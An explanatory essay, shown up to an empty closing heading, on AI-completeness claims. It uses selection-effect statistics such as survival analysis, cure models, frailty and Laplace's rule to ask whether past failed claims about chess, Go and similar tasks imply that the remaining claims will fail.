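# Selection effects in the track record of AI-completeness claims

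## AI-completeness claims and the argument from those that failed

Researchers in artificial intelligence call a task "AI-complete" when they believe that no machine could do it without general intelligence, meaning the ability of one system to do most or all of the mental tasks people can do, including new ones. Informally, "AI-hard" and "AGI-hard" usually mean the same thing (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Someone who makes an AI-completeness claim about translation, for example, believes that a program able to translate as well as a skilled human could also do nearly everything else people do with their minds.

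People have claimed that tasks in games, language, vision and many other areas are AI-complete, and machines have since done a number of those tasks. Some writers argue that because these earlier claims failed, those still standing will probably fail too. Whether the history supports that conclusion depends on which claims people wrote down, which ones they remember, and what happened to the rest.

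### The term and its history

Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the study of how much computation it takes to solve a problem. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, and a fast program can turn any other problem with quickly checkable answers into an instance of that problem. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete, and researchers have since found many more.

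Montalvo's term applied the idea to AI. Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Daydreaming and Computation*, calling daydreaming another AI-complete problem and reasoning that solving any one problem in AI would lead to solutions to all the others.

Programmers met the word "AI-complete" in the Jargon File, a glossary of their slang that Eric Raymond edited, which included it from 1991. The entry defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", which means building a human-level intelligence, and calls such a problem "just too hard". Its two examples are a system that can see as well as a human and one that can understand and speak a language as well as a human. According to the entry, both may look like separate modules, but all attempts so far had failed because of the amount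 of context and intelligence they seemed to need. For twelve years the editors kept this open claim, one whose task no machine has yet done, almost unchanged except for the year in parentheses after "so far". The year was 1991 in the original entry, 1993 in the edition published then, and 2003 in a later one.

Stuart Shapiro's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1992 and later revised, has a section on AI-complete tasks. It calls a whole area of research AI-complete if solving the problem of that area "is equivalent to solving the entire AI problem". The revised list covers natural language, problem solving and search, knowledge representation and reasoning, learning, vision, and robotics, with a brief argument for each. Shapiro argues that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, and that people have put, or could put, virtually all their knowledge into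 words, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. He also argues that the ultimate learning machine would acquire general intelligence along with everything else. He is more careful about vision, writing that general intelligence "may be needed" to interpret images if "interpreting" is taken broadly enough. If it means only naming the objects in a photograph, the argument no longer holds. Unless a claim specifies which meaning it uses, it is unclear which program would prove it wrong.

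Shapiro's "equivalent" means both that a machine with general intelligence could do the task and that a machine that does the task must have general intelligence. Few people dispute the first statement. The record of failed claims bears on the second, and one machine that does the task without general intelligence is enough to refute it.

### Why the analogy is loose

Computer scientists prove that a problem is NP-complete by giving a procedure that converts one problem into another. Nobody has proved such a reduction between real tasks like seeing and conversing, so an AI-completeness claim is a conjecture about what a task requires.

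John McCarthy's *AI-completeness* (2007), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, called the notion worthwhile "even though no-one has proved anything to be AI complete". McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed his own candidate, the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, is valid. He conceded in the same message that this problem is undecidable, so no program, even a generally intelligent one, could settle every case.

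In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tried to supply the missing proofs. His starting point is a "Human Oracle", an imaginary function that takes in a text and returns whatever answer the pooled minds of all humans could produce. An "AI problem" is any problem the oracle can solve. A problem C is then AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

1. C is itself an AI problem.
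2. Some algorithm can convert any AI problem into C in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input.

Yampolskiy's first example is the Turing Test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a judge converse with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Any problem that the oracle can solve can be written as a question for the judge to ask. The answer that passes the test is the solution to the problem, so every AI problem can be converted into part of a Turing Test. Yampolskiy then extends the argument to other problems. A machine that answers questions at a human level, and can draw on the earlier conversation, could pass the test. A machine that understands speech at a human level could answer written questions if text-to-speech software read them aloud to it.

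The first of these steps succeeds largely because of how Yampolskiy defines the test. The judge may ask anything, and the oracle determines what counts as a passing answer, so the test includes every human task as a possible question and an examinee who passes can do whatever people can do. Nobody has a comparable way of turning an arbitrary human problem into a driving or translation task. A real Turing Test is also a finite conversation with a particular judge, and a machine might pass one without being able to answer everything another judge might have asked.

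Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is that a task is AI-complete if an instance of it could encode any question from a Turing Test. He argues that chess fails because a starting position can hold only limited information. If he is right, anyone who once thought chess needed general intelligence had misclassified it, and could in principle have known. But chess programs already beat every human player when he wrote this, as he points out. The rule has to be tested on tasks whose outcome is not yet known. He did classify one such task, programming, as AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem. He defined programming as turning a plain-language description into source code that meets all its stated and unstated requirements.

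Yampolskiy also reviews an earlier attempt, made in 2003 by Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who devised the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. They defined a problem as hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution is hard to find. Yampolskiy observes that this amounts to a democratic vote. Under this definition, a problem that is hard at one date may not be hard later.

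Most people who use the term "AI-complete" have no formal definition in mind. *AI Complete*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, says the term usually serves "to communicate the qualitative difficulty of a problem". It can still have practical consequences. Latent Space's *What is AGI-hard* (2022), a post for people who build and fund AI products, treats the label as a way to end arguments with anyone who dismisses an obstacle by saying that more data will solve it. The post advises founders to assume that AGI-hard tasks are impossible, or not worth working on, unless they also have a plan for building AGI. The tasks it puts in or near this category include a language tutor that senses a learner's difficulty and adjusts to it, a therapist at or above human ability, and the derivation of relativity from thought experiments.

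### The argument from the record

Someone who doubts a claim of this sort can answer by pointing to its predecessors. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. In the past, people claimed that tasks A, B and C needed general intelligence.
2. Machines that lacked general intelligence have since done A, B and C.
3. So claims of this kind have usually been false.
4. Someone now makes a claim of the same kind about task D.
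5. So the new claim is probably false.

People who use the argument in conversation tend to state the first two premises and skip to the conclusion. Bailey gives this short version in the blog post *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, writing that tasks people thought "would require strong AI turned out to be possible with weak AI". Strong AI here is AI at or above the human level, and weak AI is a system built for a narrow task. Bailey's explanation is that people thought chess could only be played really well the way humans play it, which draws on many abilities, so a machine seemed to need all of them too. Then IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the best human player.

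That explanation may be more useful than the list it accompanies. If people make these claims because they mistake the human way of doing a task for the only way, a critic can check the reasoning behind the claim about D for that mistake, and finding it would count against the claim however many earlier ones had failed. An argument from the list alone depends on premise 3, where "usually" covers all the claims people made, while A, B and C are only the ones that somebody chose to mention.

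Julian Togelius (2020), a computer scientist who works on AI and games, describes the same sequence as a habit of the whole field. Researchers pick a task they think is essential to intelligence, a machine does it, everyone concludes that the task never needed intelligence, and "the goalpost moves". He does not mind this, because each round "teaches us something about the tasks our machines just mastered". But he goes further than the argument above. He says real general AI will "Probably never" arrive, and compares pursuing it to chasing a cloud that only looks solid from a distance.

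Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes at length another extrapolation, by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1998 Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and advancing computer performance as a flood. The water had covered arithmetic and rote memory, had reached the foothills of theorem proving and chess, and would at the 1998 rate submerge the peaks, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, "within another half century". Moravec was predicting that machines would do these tasks, not that the machines would lack general intelligence. If the first machine to master social interaction turned out to be generally intelligent, the claim that social interaction is AI-complete would survive. A fallen task (one that a machine has since done to the stated standard) counts as a refutation only when people agree that the machine lacked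 general intelligence.

That agreement depends on what "general" means. In the 2021 paper, Yampolskiy defines a general agent as one that can learn anything any other agent can learn, and concludes that humans are not general. By his definition, every AI-completeness claim about an ordinary human task would be false, because people can do the task without being general. The claims are worth arguing about only if general intelligence means roughly the human range of abilities, which is how most claimants use the term.

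Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the belief that "Narrow AI is on a continuum with general AI" among the fallacies of her field, and asks how anyone can assess progress towards general AI. If she is right, a long run of narrow successes need not bring the remaining tasks any closer, which counts against Moravec's flood. Her objection weakens the numbered argument less, because that argument concludes that the next claim is wrong about what its task requires and does not assume a continuum. The Latent Space post flatly rejects extrapolating from past successes, but does not address the past claims that failed.

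Gary Marcus's *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) uses the same form of argument against the optimists. He writes that breathless predictions of AGI "are nothing new; they still aren't true". His opening example is Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve. Vision is also one of the Jargon File's two original examples of an AI-complete problem. It can therefore be listed among the tasks that experts wrongly thought easy, and perhaps some day also among those they wrongly thought would need general intelligence. The two lists would support different lessons about trusting experts, and neither was compiled by sampling expert opinion.

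### Base rates, reference classes and denominators

Suppose, for example, that an investment company was running 50 funds ten years ago and has since closed 30 of them because they did badly. Of the 20 that remain, 15 have beaten the market over those ten years. If the company told an investor only about the remaining funds, its record would suggest a 75 per cent chance that a new fund will do well. With the closed funds included, the record is 15 out of 50, or 30 per cent.

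The 50 funds are the reference class, the set of past cases with which the investor compares the new one. Their number, which includes both successes and failures, is the denominator. The 30 per cent is the base rate, the share of the class that turned out a given way, and the investor should start from it before looking at anything particular to the new fund. The company did not lie, but the share it quoted was only of the funds that still existed.

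Choosing the reference class takes judgement even when the figures are complete. If the 50 funds all held government bonds and the new one will buy shares in small technology firms, the investor may do better to look at other managers' small-company funds, which could have quite a different base rate.

The argument from the record uses a tally of fallen tasks as evidence about AI-completeness claims in general. The tally needs a denominator, which is the number of claims people made. Ten refuted claims out of twelve would be a damning record, but ten out of two hundred would not, although some of the other hundred and ninety might still fall. The fund company hid its failures, whereas the tally includes only failures and omits the claims that still stand. Shapiro noticed that the field itself produces the reverse picture. Once a program conquers a task, people stop counting the task as AI,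 so "AI is left with only its failures", meaning the tasks that remain unsolved.

The choice of reference class matters here too. A doubter could compare the claim about a human-level therapist with claims about board games or with claims about tasks that involve understanding another person, and there is no reason to expect the two classes to have the same base rate.

The record can mislead in four ways. The tally leaves out open claims and unscorable claims, which are too vague for independent judges to agree on what would refute them. People remember some claims better than others, and researchers do not choose at random which tasks to attempt.

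## What a count of fallen tasks can and cannot show

A single narrow machine can refute an AI-completeness claim, as Deep Blue did for chess, but nobody can prove a claim right until machines with general intelligence exist. Until then, when machines keep failing at a task, an observer cannot tell whether the task requires general intelligence or whether nobody has found the right narrow method yet. The only claims with known outcomes are therefore refuted ones, however many of the others are true.

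### A tally that always reads 100 per cent

Suppose people have claimed that 100 tasks are AI-complete, and machines without general intelligence have since done 25 of them. The other 75 claims are open. The table gives two possible situations.

| | If 40 claims are false | If 90 claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted so far | 25 | 25 |
| False but still open | 15 | 65 |
| True, and therefore open | 60 | 10 |
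| Refuted claims among the settled ones | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The tally is the same in both situations, although most of the claims are true in one and nine in ten are false in the other. It therefore gives no reason to favor either.

The 25 refuted claims set a lower bound of 25 per cent on the share of false claims, though all 100 could be false. In general, if machines without general intelligence have done k of N tasks, the share of false claims is between k/N and 1. The lower bound rises when such machines do another task, and it drops if someone finds old, unrefuted claims that the list missed, because they add to N. If 20 of the 100 claims are too vague to score, the bound for the remaining 80 is 25/80, or 31 per cent. These figures are invented, and the share for real claims depends on the rules for counting them.

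A bet with a deadline avoids part of the problem because whoever bet against the machine wins if it hasn't succeeded by that date, although the other side can win sooner. AI-completeness claims have no deadline, so they can't be confirmed this way.

Evidence for an AI-completeness claim will remain weaker than evidence against it, even after general machines arrive. The claim survives if the first machine to do the task has general intelligence, but an engineer could later build a narrow system that does the task equally well, which would show that the claim was false.

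### Whether today's language models count as general

According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), all the AI systems in practical use until very recently were so clearly narrow that no serious researcher claimed they were general. A narrow system in this sense usually needs some human reprogramming when its task or setting changes even slightly.

Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can respond to almost any written request, are harder to classify. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), most experts agree that general-purpose AI can converse fluently in many languages and can write and debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks. Most also agree that it cannot carry out projects lasting several days on its own, do useful housework with a robot, or solve maths and science problems that need novel insight. The item about mathematics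 may already be out of date. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by one of its models, many with proofs that a computer can check.

Suppose that language models were the first machines to do 10 of the 25 fallen tasks. Two people who agree about what each machine has done can still disagree about how many claims have been refuted. Someone who considers these models narrow will count all 25 settled claims as refuted, which gives a lower bound of 25 per cent on the share of the 100 claims that are false. Someone who considers them general will count 15 claims as refuted and 10 as confirmed, so the refuted share of settled claims drops to 60 per cent and the lower bound to 15 per cent. If the 10 confirmations hold up, at most 90 of the 100 claims can be false, which gives an upper bound as well.

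More evidence about the models may not settle their disagreement. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that defining general intelligence as the ability to solve any problem sets an impossible standard, since some problems are provably beyond every algorithm. If the definition covers only a limited family of tasks, a system is general only relative to that family. Language models will probably count as general if the family contains only written tasks, but not if it includes housework.

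If any machine's success at a task counts as proof that the task never needed general intelligence, no AI-completeness claim can ever be confirmed, even by a machine that has general intelligence. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences where the answer seems to take common sense. When Hector Levesque and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2012, Craig Boutillier remarked that challenges often get solved sooner or later, and asked whether success alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), written after programs had succeeded, concludes that solving the sentences does not show commonsense reasoning, let alone intelligence. That conclusion is reasonable for this test, but it should not be assumed whenever a machine succeeds at a task. Judges need other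 evidence about the machine, such as how it does on tasks that nobody had in mind when they built it.

### Claims whose outcome is still unknown

The lower bound treats all open claims alike, but a claim made last year has had less time to fall than one made in 1990. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They may know that a patient lived for at least eight years, but not how much longer the patient will live. Statisticians call this censoring, and a claim is censored if its outcome was still unknown when observation stopped.

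In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way to use such cases. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the share of cases still surviving t years after they began:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n), over every year up to t in which something failed

Here d is the number of cases that fail in a given year, and n is the number still under observation just before. A censored case counts in n until its observation ends.

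In an example with ten claims, three fell after 5, 12 and 20 years. Three others are still open but were made only 8, 15 and 18 years ago, so we have observed them only up to those ages. The remaining four are open after 30 years.

| Age at which a claim fell | Claims still under observation (n) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 12 years | 8 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 20 years | 5 | 4/5 | 0.63 |

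Eight claims are still under observation when the second one falls, because one has already fallen and another has been observed for only 8 years. Two more have been observed for only 15 and 18 years, which leaves five when the third falls. By this calculation, 63 per cent of claims survive for 20 years and 37 per cent fall.

The tally for the same ten claims is 3 of 3. Dividing by all ten gives 3 of 10, or 30 per cent, which is too low because it counts the three younger claims as surviving to age 20. Leaving those three out gives 3 of 7, or 43 per cent, which is too high because it omits their combined 41 years of survival.

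Ten claims are too few for a precise estimate. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for the uncertainty of a survival curve, gives a standard error of about 0.18, so the true share of tasks that fall within 20 years could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to about 70 per cent.

The method also assumes that the censored claims were as likely to fall as others of the same age, which is doubtful for claims about AI. Large language models appeared within a few years of a claim made in 2018, but the machines available in the first few years after a 1990 claim were much weaker. With hundreds of claims, a statistician could draw a separate curve for each decade, but ten claims are too few to divide.

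Leaving out the cases that have not had time to fail has already misled people about AI predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala compared predictions of when human-level AI would arrive with those that had already proved wrong. Because the two sets looked alike, they inferred that recent predictions were likely to be wrong in similar ways. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this does not follow. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Ten-year predictions make up a third of the whole set but half of the failures, because short predictions run out first. If the failures look like the whole set anyway, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones, which undermines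 the comparison. AI-completeness claims have no deadlines, but those that have fallen are also the ones that could fall soonest.

### The share of claims that will never fall

The survival curve for the ten claims stays flat at 0.63 from year 20 to year 30 because no claim falls in those years. Someone could take this as a sign that about 63 per cent of the claims are true and will never fall.

Cancer researchers often see a curve like this, because some patients are cured and the rest are not. They use a formula known as a mixture cure model:

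S(t) = p + (1 − p) S0(t)

Here p is the share of patients who are cured, and S0(t) is the survival curve of those who are not. S0(t) approaches zero over time, so the curve for all patients levels off at p. For AI-completeness claims, p is the share of true claims, and S0(t) describes how quickly false claims fall.

The formula helps to find p only if observation has lasted long enough. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, explain that observation has to extend to the latest time at which an uncured patient could still die. If it ends sooner, some uncured patients look exactly like cured ones, and the estimate of p tends to be too high. Researchers often take a long flat stretch at the end of a curve as a sign that they have waited long enough. According to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival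 data with a cure fraction* (2024), judging this by eye can be ambiguous and can lead them to overestimate the cured share.

The table compares two situations in which 63 per cent of claims still stand after 20 years. In the first, every claim is false, and claims fall at a constant rate of about 2.3 per cent a year. In the second, half the claims are true, and the false ones fall at about 6.7 per cent a year.

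| Years since the claim | Still standing if none are true | Still standing if half are true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 75% |
| 20 | 63% | 63% |
| 30 | 50% | 57% |
| 60 | 25% | 51% |
| 100 | 10% | 50% |

The curves stay within about 4 points of each other for the first 20 years. The standard error for ten claims was 18 points, so the curves would be hard to tell apart even with a much longer list. After 60 years the difference is obvious, but people have been calling tasks AI-complete for only about 40 years.

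Silva-Resende and colleagues calculate how much longer researchers should wait. One threshold they describe, taken from earlier work by others, is the time at which fewer than 10 per cent of the patients who will die of the disease are still alive. In the table, 90 per cent of the false claims have fallen after about 34 years if half the claims are true, and after about 100 years if none are. An observer therefore can't tell how long to wait without already knowing what share of the claims is true. Cancer researchers can assume a mathematical form for S0 and extrapolate the fitted curve, and their confidence in that form is based on data from many thousands of patients. Nobody has comparable data on how long false claims about AI take to fall.

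p is also harder to interpret for claims than for patients, because a false claim may never be refuted. Nobody may want to pay for a narrow system that does the task, or a general system may do it first and everyone may lose interest in building a narrow one. An estimate of p from the record would include these false claims along with the true ones.

### Easy tasks fall first

How fast claims fall depends on the share that are false, but also on how hard the tasks are and which ones researchers attempt. Researchers tend to work on tasks that look within reach, so as the easier ones fall, the remaining claims are increasingly about hard tasks.

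Balan and Putter (2020) describe the mathematics of this effect in *A tutorial on frailty models*. The hazard is the chance per year that something fails, given that it has survived so far. Suppose all claims share a basic hazard L, but each has its own multiplier Z, called its frailty. A claim with Z = 2 is twice as likely to fall in any year as a claim with Z = 1, and a true claim has Z = 0. The chance that a claim with frailty Z is still standing after t years is exp(−ZLt).

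Someone who looks at the whole group sees an average over all these claims. If the multipliers have a mean of 1 and a variance of v, and follow the bell-like but lopsided pattern known as a gamma distribution, the share standing after t years is:

S(t) = (1 + vLt)^(−1/v)

The average hazard among those still standing is then:

L / (1 + vLt)

With L = 0.05 and v = 1, a new claim has on average a 5 per cent chance per year of falling. After 40 years the average hazard among the survivors is 0.05/(1 + 2), or about 0.017. The average multiplier is a third of what it was because the claims that were easy to refute have fallen, not because any single claim has become harder to refute.

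In this example, a third of the claims fall in their first ten years, but only 14 per cent of those that survive for 40 years fall in the next ten. Applying the early rate to a task that has resisted for 40 years would overestimate its chance of falling by more than a factor of two.

The gamma distribution makes the algebra easy, but it also has some justification. According to *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration*, Abbring and van den Berg showed that in many models of this type the survivors' multipliers move closer to a gamma distribution over time, even if they started with another. The formula with a constant L is more questionable, because AI research does not advance at a constant pace.

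An observer may also misread the pace. In one of Balan and Putter's examples, every individual's hazard rises every year, but the group's hazard can rise, peak and then decline because the frailest individuals have already gone. Similarly, machines could be improving faster every year while fewer of the old claims fell. Balan and Putter also point out that, without strong assumptions or other information about the individuals, the group's curve cannot show whether its members differ in frailty or the hazard itself is changing. So if falls become rarer, the record alone is not enough to tell whether progress has slowed or the remaining tasks are harder.

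### Which claims people remember

All of these calculations start from a complete list of claims, which someone arguing from memory does not have. When an expert declares a task impossible without general intelligence, more people retell the story if the expert is later proved wrong than if the claim has not been disproved yet.

Suppose that 30 of 100 claims have fallen, and that people remember 90 per cent of the fallen claims (27) and 20 per cent of the open ones (14). Of the 41 remembered claims, 66 per cent have fallen. That is more than double the true figure of 30 per cent, even though nobody has lied or made a mistake about any individual claim.

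In general, if a share f of claims has fallen, and people remember fallen claims with probability a and open ones with probability b, the share that appears to have fallen is:

fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

The size of the bias depends only on the ratio of a to b. Here the ratio is 4.5, so the odds that a remembered claim has fallen are 4.5 times the true odds. Dividing by 4.5 recovers the true odds. For example, if a list shows 90 per cent of claims fallen, the odds are 9 to 1, so the true odds are 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. If people remember no open claims, b is zero and the list will always show 100 per cent.

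Nobody has measured a and b for AI-completeness claims, and 4.5 is only an illustration. The ratio could be below 1 in some sources. The Jargon File's two examples, for instance, were both open claims. A list drawn from definitions of "AI-complete" would probably over-represent open claims, and a list drawn from arguments against the idea would over-represent fallen ones.

### Falls that come in groups

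A list of 20 fallen tasks may hold fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence, because a single new method can solve several tasks at once, as language models did with a number of language tasks. If the same advance lets machines translate, summarise and answer questions, three claims have failed, but together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

Researchers who test groups of people correct for this with a quantity known as the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for studies that assign whole classes of students to different teaching methods:

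design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of students in a class, and ρ measures how alike students in the same class are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of students by the design effect gives the number of independent students that would provide the same information.

If 20 tasks come in groups of 5 and ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, and the 20 tasks are equivalent to about 6 independent ones. In educational studies ρ is mostly between 0 and 0.2, and at 0.2 the same tasks would be equivalent to about 11. A higher ρ seems reasonable for tasks that fell to a single method, but no one has estimated it. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that measuring more than one member of a group has no advantage if all its members are identical, in which case the 20 tasks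 would be equivalent to 4.

Groups matter for the next claim too, since it may belong to one. Balan and Putter extend their method to individuals who share a single multiplier Z because they belong to the same cluster. If Z follows a gamma distribution with variance 1, the best estimate of it for a given cluster is:

(1 + number of failures so far) / (1 + failures to be expected if Z were 1)

The expected number of falls is L multiplied by the total years for which members of the cluster have been at risk. For example, two groups of five claims might each be observed for ten years, with L = 0.05 as before. In the language group, three claims fall, after 4, 6 and 8 years, and two remain open. The five have been at risk for 38 years in all, so the expected number of falls is 1.9 and the estimate of Z is 4/2.9, or about 1.4. In the physical-work group, none falls in 50 years at risk, so the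 expected number is 2.5 and the estimate is 1/3.5, or about 0.3. These estimates put the hazard of an open claim at about 7 per cent a year in the language group and 1.4 per cent in the other. A tally that mixed the groups would give someone who doubts an open claim the same estimate for either group.

### Twelve out of twelve

When every case on record has had the same outcome, some people predict the next one with a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has happened s times in n trials, the formula gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that it will happen in the next trial. For 12 refuted claims out of 12 settled ones, it gives 13/14, or 93 per cent, as the chance that the next claim is false.

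Laplace's rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance, that the cases are independent, and that all values of that chance are equally likely before any evidence. Tasks of different difficulty do not have the same chance, and tasks solved by the same method are not independent. If 12 such cases count as only 4 independent ones, the rule gives 5/6, or 83 per cent.

The rule also assumes that the observer would have seen a case that turned out the other way, which does not hold for AI-completeness claims. All 12 settled claims would be refuted ones whether half of all claims were true or almost none were. The lack of confirmed claims is equally likely in both cases, so it should not change anyone's opinion about which is right. An observer who starts with Laplace's assumption, under which the next claim is as likely to be true as false, should still put its chance of being true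 at 50 per cent after seeing the tally.

With the open claims added to the denominator, the rule still estimates only the share of claims refuted within the time observed so far. If the 12 refuted claims came from a list of 40, it gives 13/42, or 31 per cent. The share of claims that are false may be much larger.

### Whether the lower bound is enough

A doubter can accept all this and argue from the lower bound alone. At least 25 of the 100 claims are certainly false, and the people who made them were presumably as sure as the people who make such claims today. The doubter can conclude that nobody who relies on the same kind of reasoning should be 95 per cent sure of the next claim.

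Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about past theories, many of which were successful but turned out to be false. Some conclude that present theories are probably false too. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, prefers a narrower reading, which he finds in the work of Larry Laudan. On this reading, the old theories show only that success is not a reliable sign of truth, and the argument does not predict that any particular theory will be overturned.

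Saatsi uses this reading to answer an objection by Marc Lange. Lange imagines a ten-member company board that has had 240 changes in ten years. A new member might infer that most of the board will soon be gone, but nine of the members may have been there throughout, with all the changes happening in the tenth seat. Saatsi accepts that this inference is a mistake, but replies that an argument about whether success is a sign of truth does not make it. The doubter's narrower argument avoids the mistake for the same reason. If most of the 25 fallen tasks were games, with a new game replacing each one that fell, while the claims about conversation and physical work stood throughout, the record would be weak evidence about whether conversation will fall. It would still show that experts can be wrong when they are sure that a task needs general intelligence.

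Both the tally and the lower bound need a denominator, the total number of claims made, to show how overconfident the claimants were. If people made 100 claims and were 95 per cent sure of each, they should have expected about 5 to be false, but 25 have already fallen. Grouping does not explain the excess, because even if the 100 claims were worth only 29 independent ones, about 7 of those would have fallen where the claimants expected one or two. If people made 1,000 claims with the same confidence, however, they should have expected 50 to be false, and 25 falls would not show overconfidence. Without a denominator, the record establishes only that some confident people were wrong, which is true of almost any field.

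The doubter's argument also assumes that the people who made the 25 claims were sure of them. Shapiro, for example, hedged his claim about vision, so its failure would not count against someone who had better grounds and expressed more confidence. A fair test would record how strongly people stated each claim and compare claims made with similar confidence.

The age of a claim also matters. The lower bound of 25 per cent on the share of false claims applies to all 100 claims when they were made, so it is a reasonable starting point for a new claim about a task that machines have barely attempted. There is no such lower bound for the 75 claims still open, since all of them may be true. If 40 of the 100 claims are false, then 15 of the 75 open ones are, or 20 per cent, and 80 per cent confidence in each open claim would be correctly calibrated.

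With a complete list, the defence succeeds against a claimant who is 95 per cent sure of a new claim and can give no reason why it differs from the 25 that fell. That claimant should be at most 75 per cent sure, or 85 per cent if language models count as general. But a claim with a 75 per cent chance of being true is still probably true, and the argument from the record concludes that the next claim is probably false. The lower bound alone would support that conclusion only if machines without general intelligence could do more than half of the tasks on the list.

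## Lists of fallen tasks compiled after the fact

People who argue that AI-completeness claims usually fail tend to cite chess, Go, translation and recognising objects in photographs, all of which machines have done to some standard. Whether these successes refute anyone depends on what people said beforehand. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, advise judging a prediction only by the words its author wrote at the time, because people misremember their old opinions as having been right. For an AI-completeness claim, those words have to show that the author thought a machine would need general intelligence to do the task, not just that the task was hard or a long way off.

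### Chess

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described how a computer could play chess before any program did. Shannon hoped that a solution would act as a "wedge" for attacking similar problems of greater significance. He noted that people generally believe skilful chess requires thinking, so a good chess program would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". He did not say which they should do. In a passage printed in Scientific American in February 1950, he expected the machine to beat its designer in some circumstances and named its inability to learn from its mistakes as its chief weakness. He did not claim that a chess machine would need general intelligence.

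Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon came closer in 1958, when they wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But they were building such a program themselves and did not think they had to solve everything else first. Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He made the prediction in a speech in November 1957 and published it with Newell the next year, so Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* dates it to 1957 and *ComputerChess History* dates what seems to be the same prediction to 1958. Someone compiling a list from secondary sources could easily count it twice. The prediction was too optimistic by 30 years.

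Douglas Hofstadter made an AI-completeness claim about chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He predicted that programs able to beat anyone at chess would not only play chess. "They will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and might say that they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, recalled the passage around the time of Deep Blue's first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis considered the speculation thoroughly disproved even though Kasparov won that match. Deep Blue played at nearly the highest level but could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. It won the rematch in May 1997.

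Davis still thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak, and Davis argued that a reasoner who can do this has far greater capacities than one who cannot, even if a later program won. That may be true, but it is a different claim, which no chess result could refute.

Later writers have also made the original claim sound firmer than it was. Hofstadter labelled his answer "Speculation" and applied it only to programs that could beat everyone at chess, but Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, reports that Hofstadter "argued" that problems such as winning at chess would require general intelligence.

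Roitblat's explanation of why the claim failed is more useful. The rules of chess specify every position, move and goal exactly, so programmers could reduce the game to searching a tree of moves and replies. He also argues that nobody can tell from a solution how the solver reached it. One of his examples is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two opposite corners, which are the same colour, are cut from a chessboard. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person could notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, but 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Both would answer no, but only the person's method works on a board of any size. Hofstadter had assumed that a program would need the more general kind of method to beat everyone at chess.

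### Go

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* about Go, which has far more possible moves than chess. He quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat humans at the game. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Hut's estimate was at least 80 years too long, but it was a prediction about timing, not a claim that Go was AI-complete.

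Johnson himself went further, writing that a win over a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". This is at most a weak AI-completeness claim, because a sign can mislead and "beginning" does not mean that AI would already be as good. Even so, people often cite the article as proof that experts thought Go needed human intelligence.

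### Translation and the meanings of words

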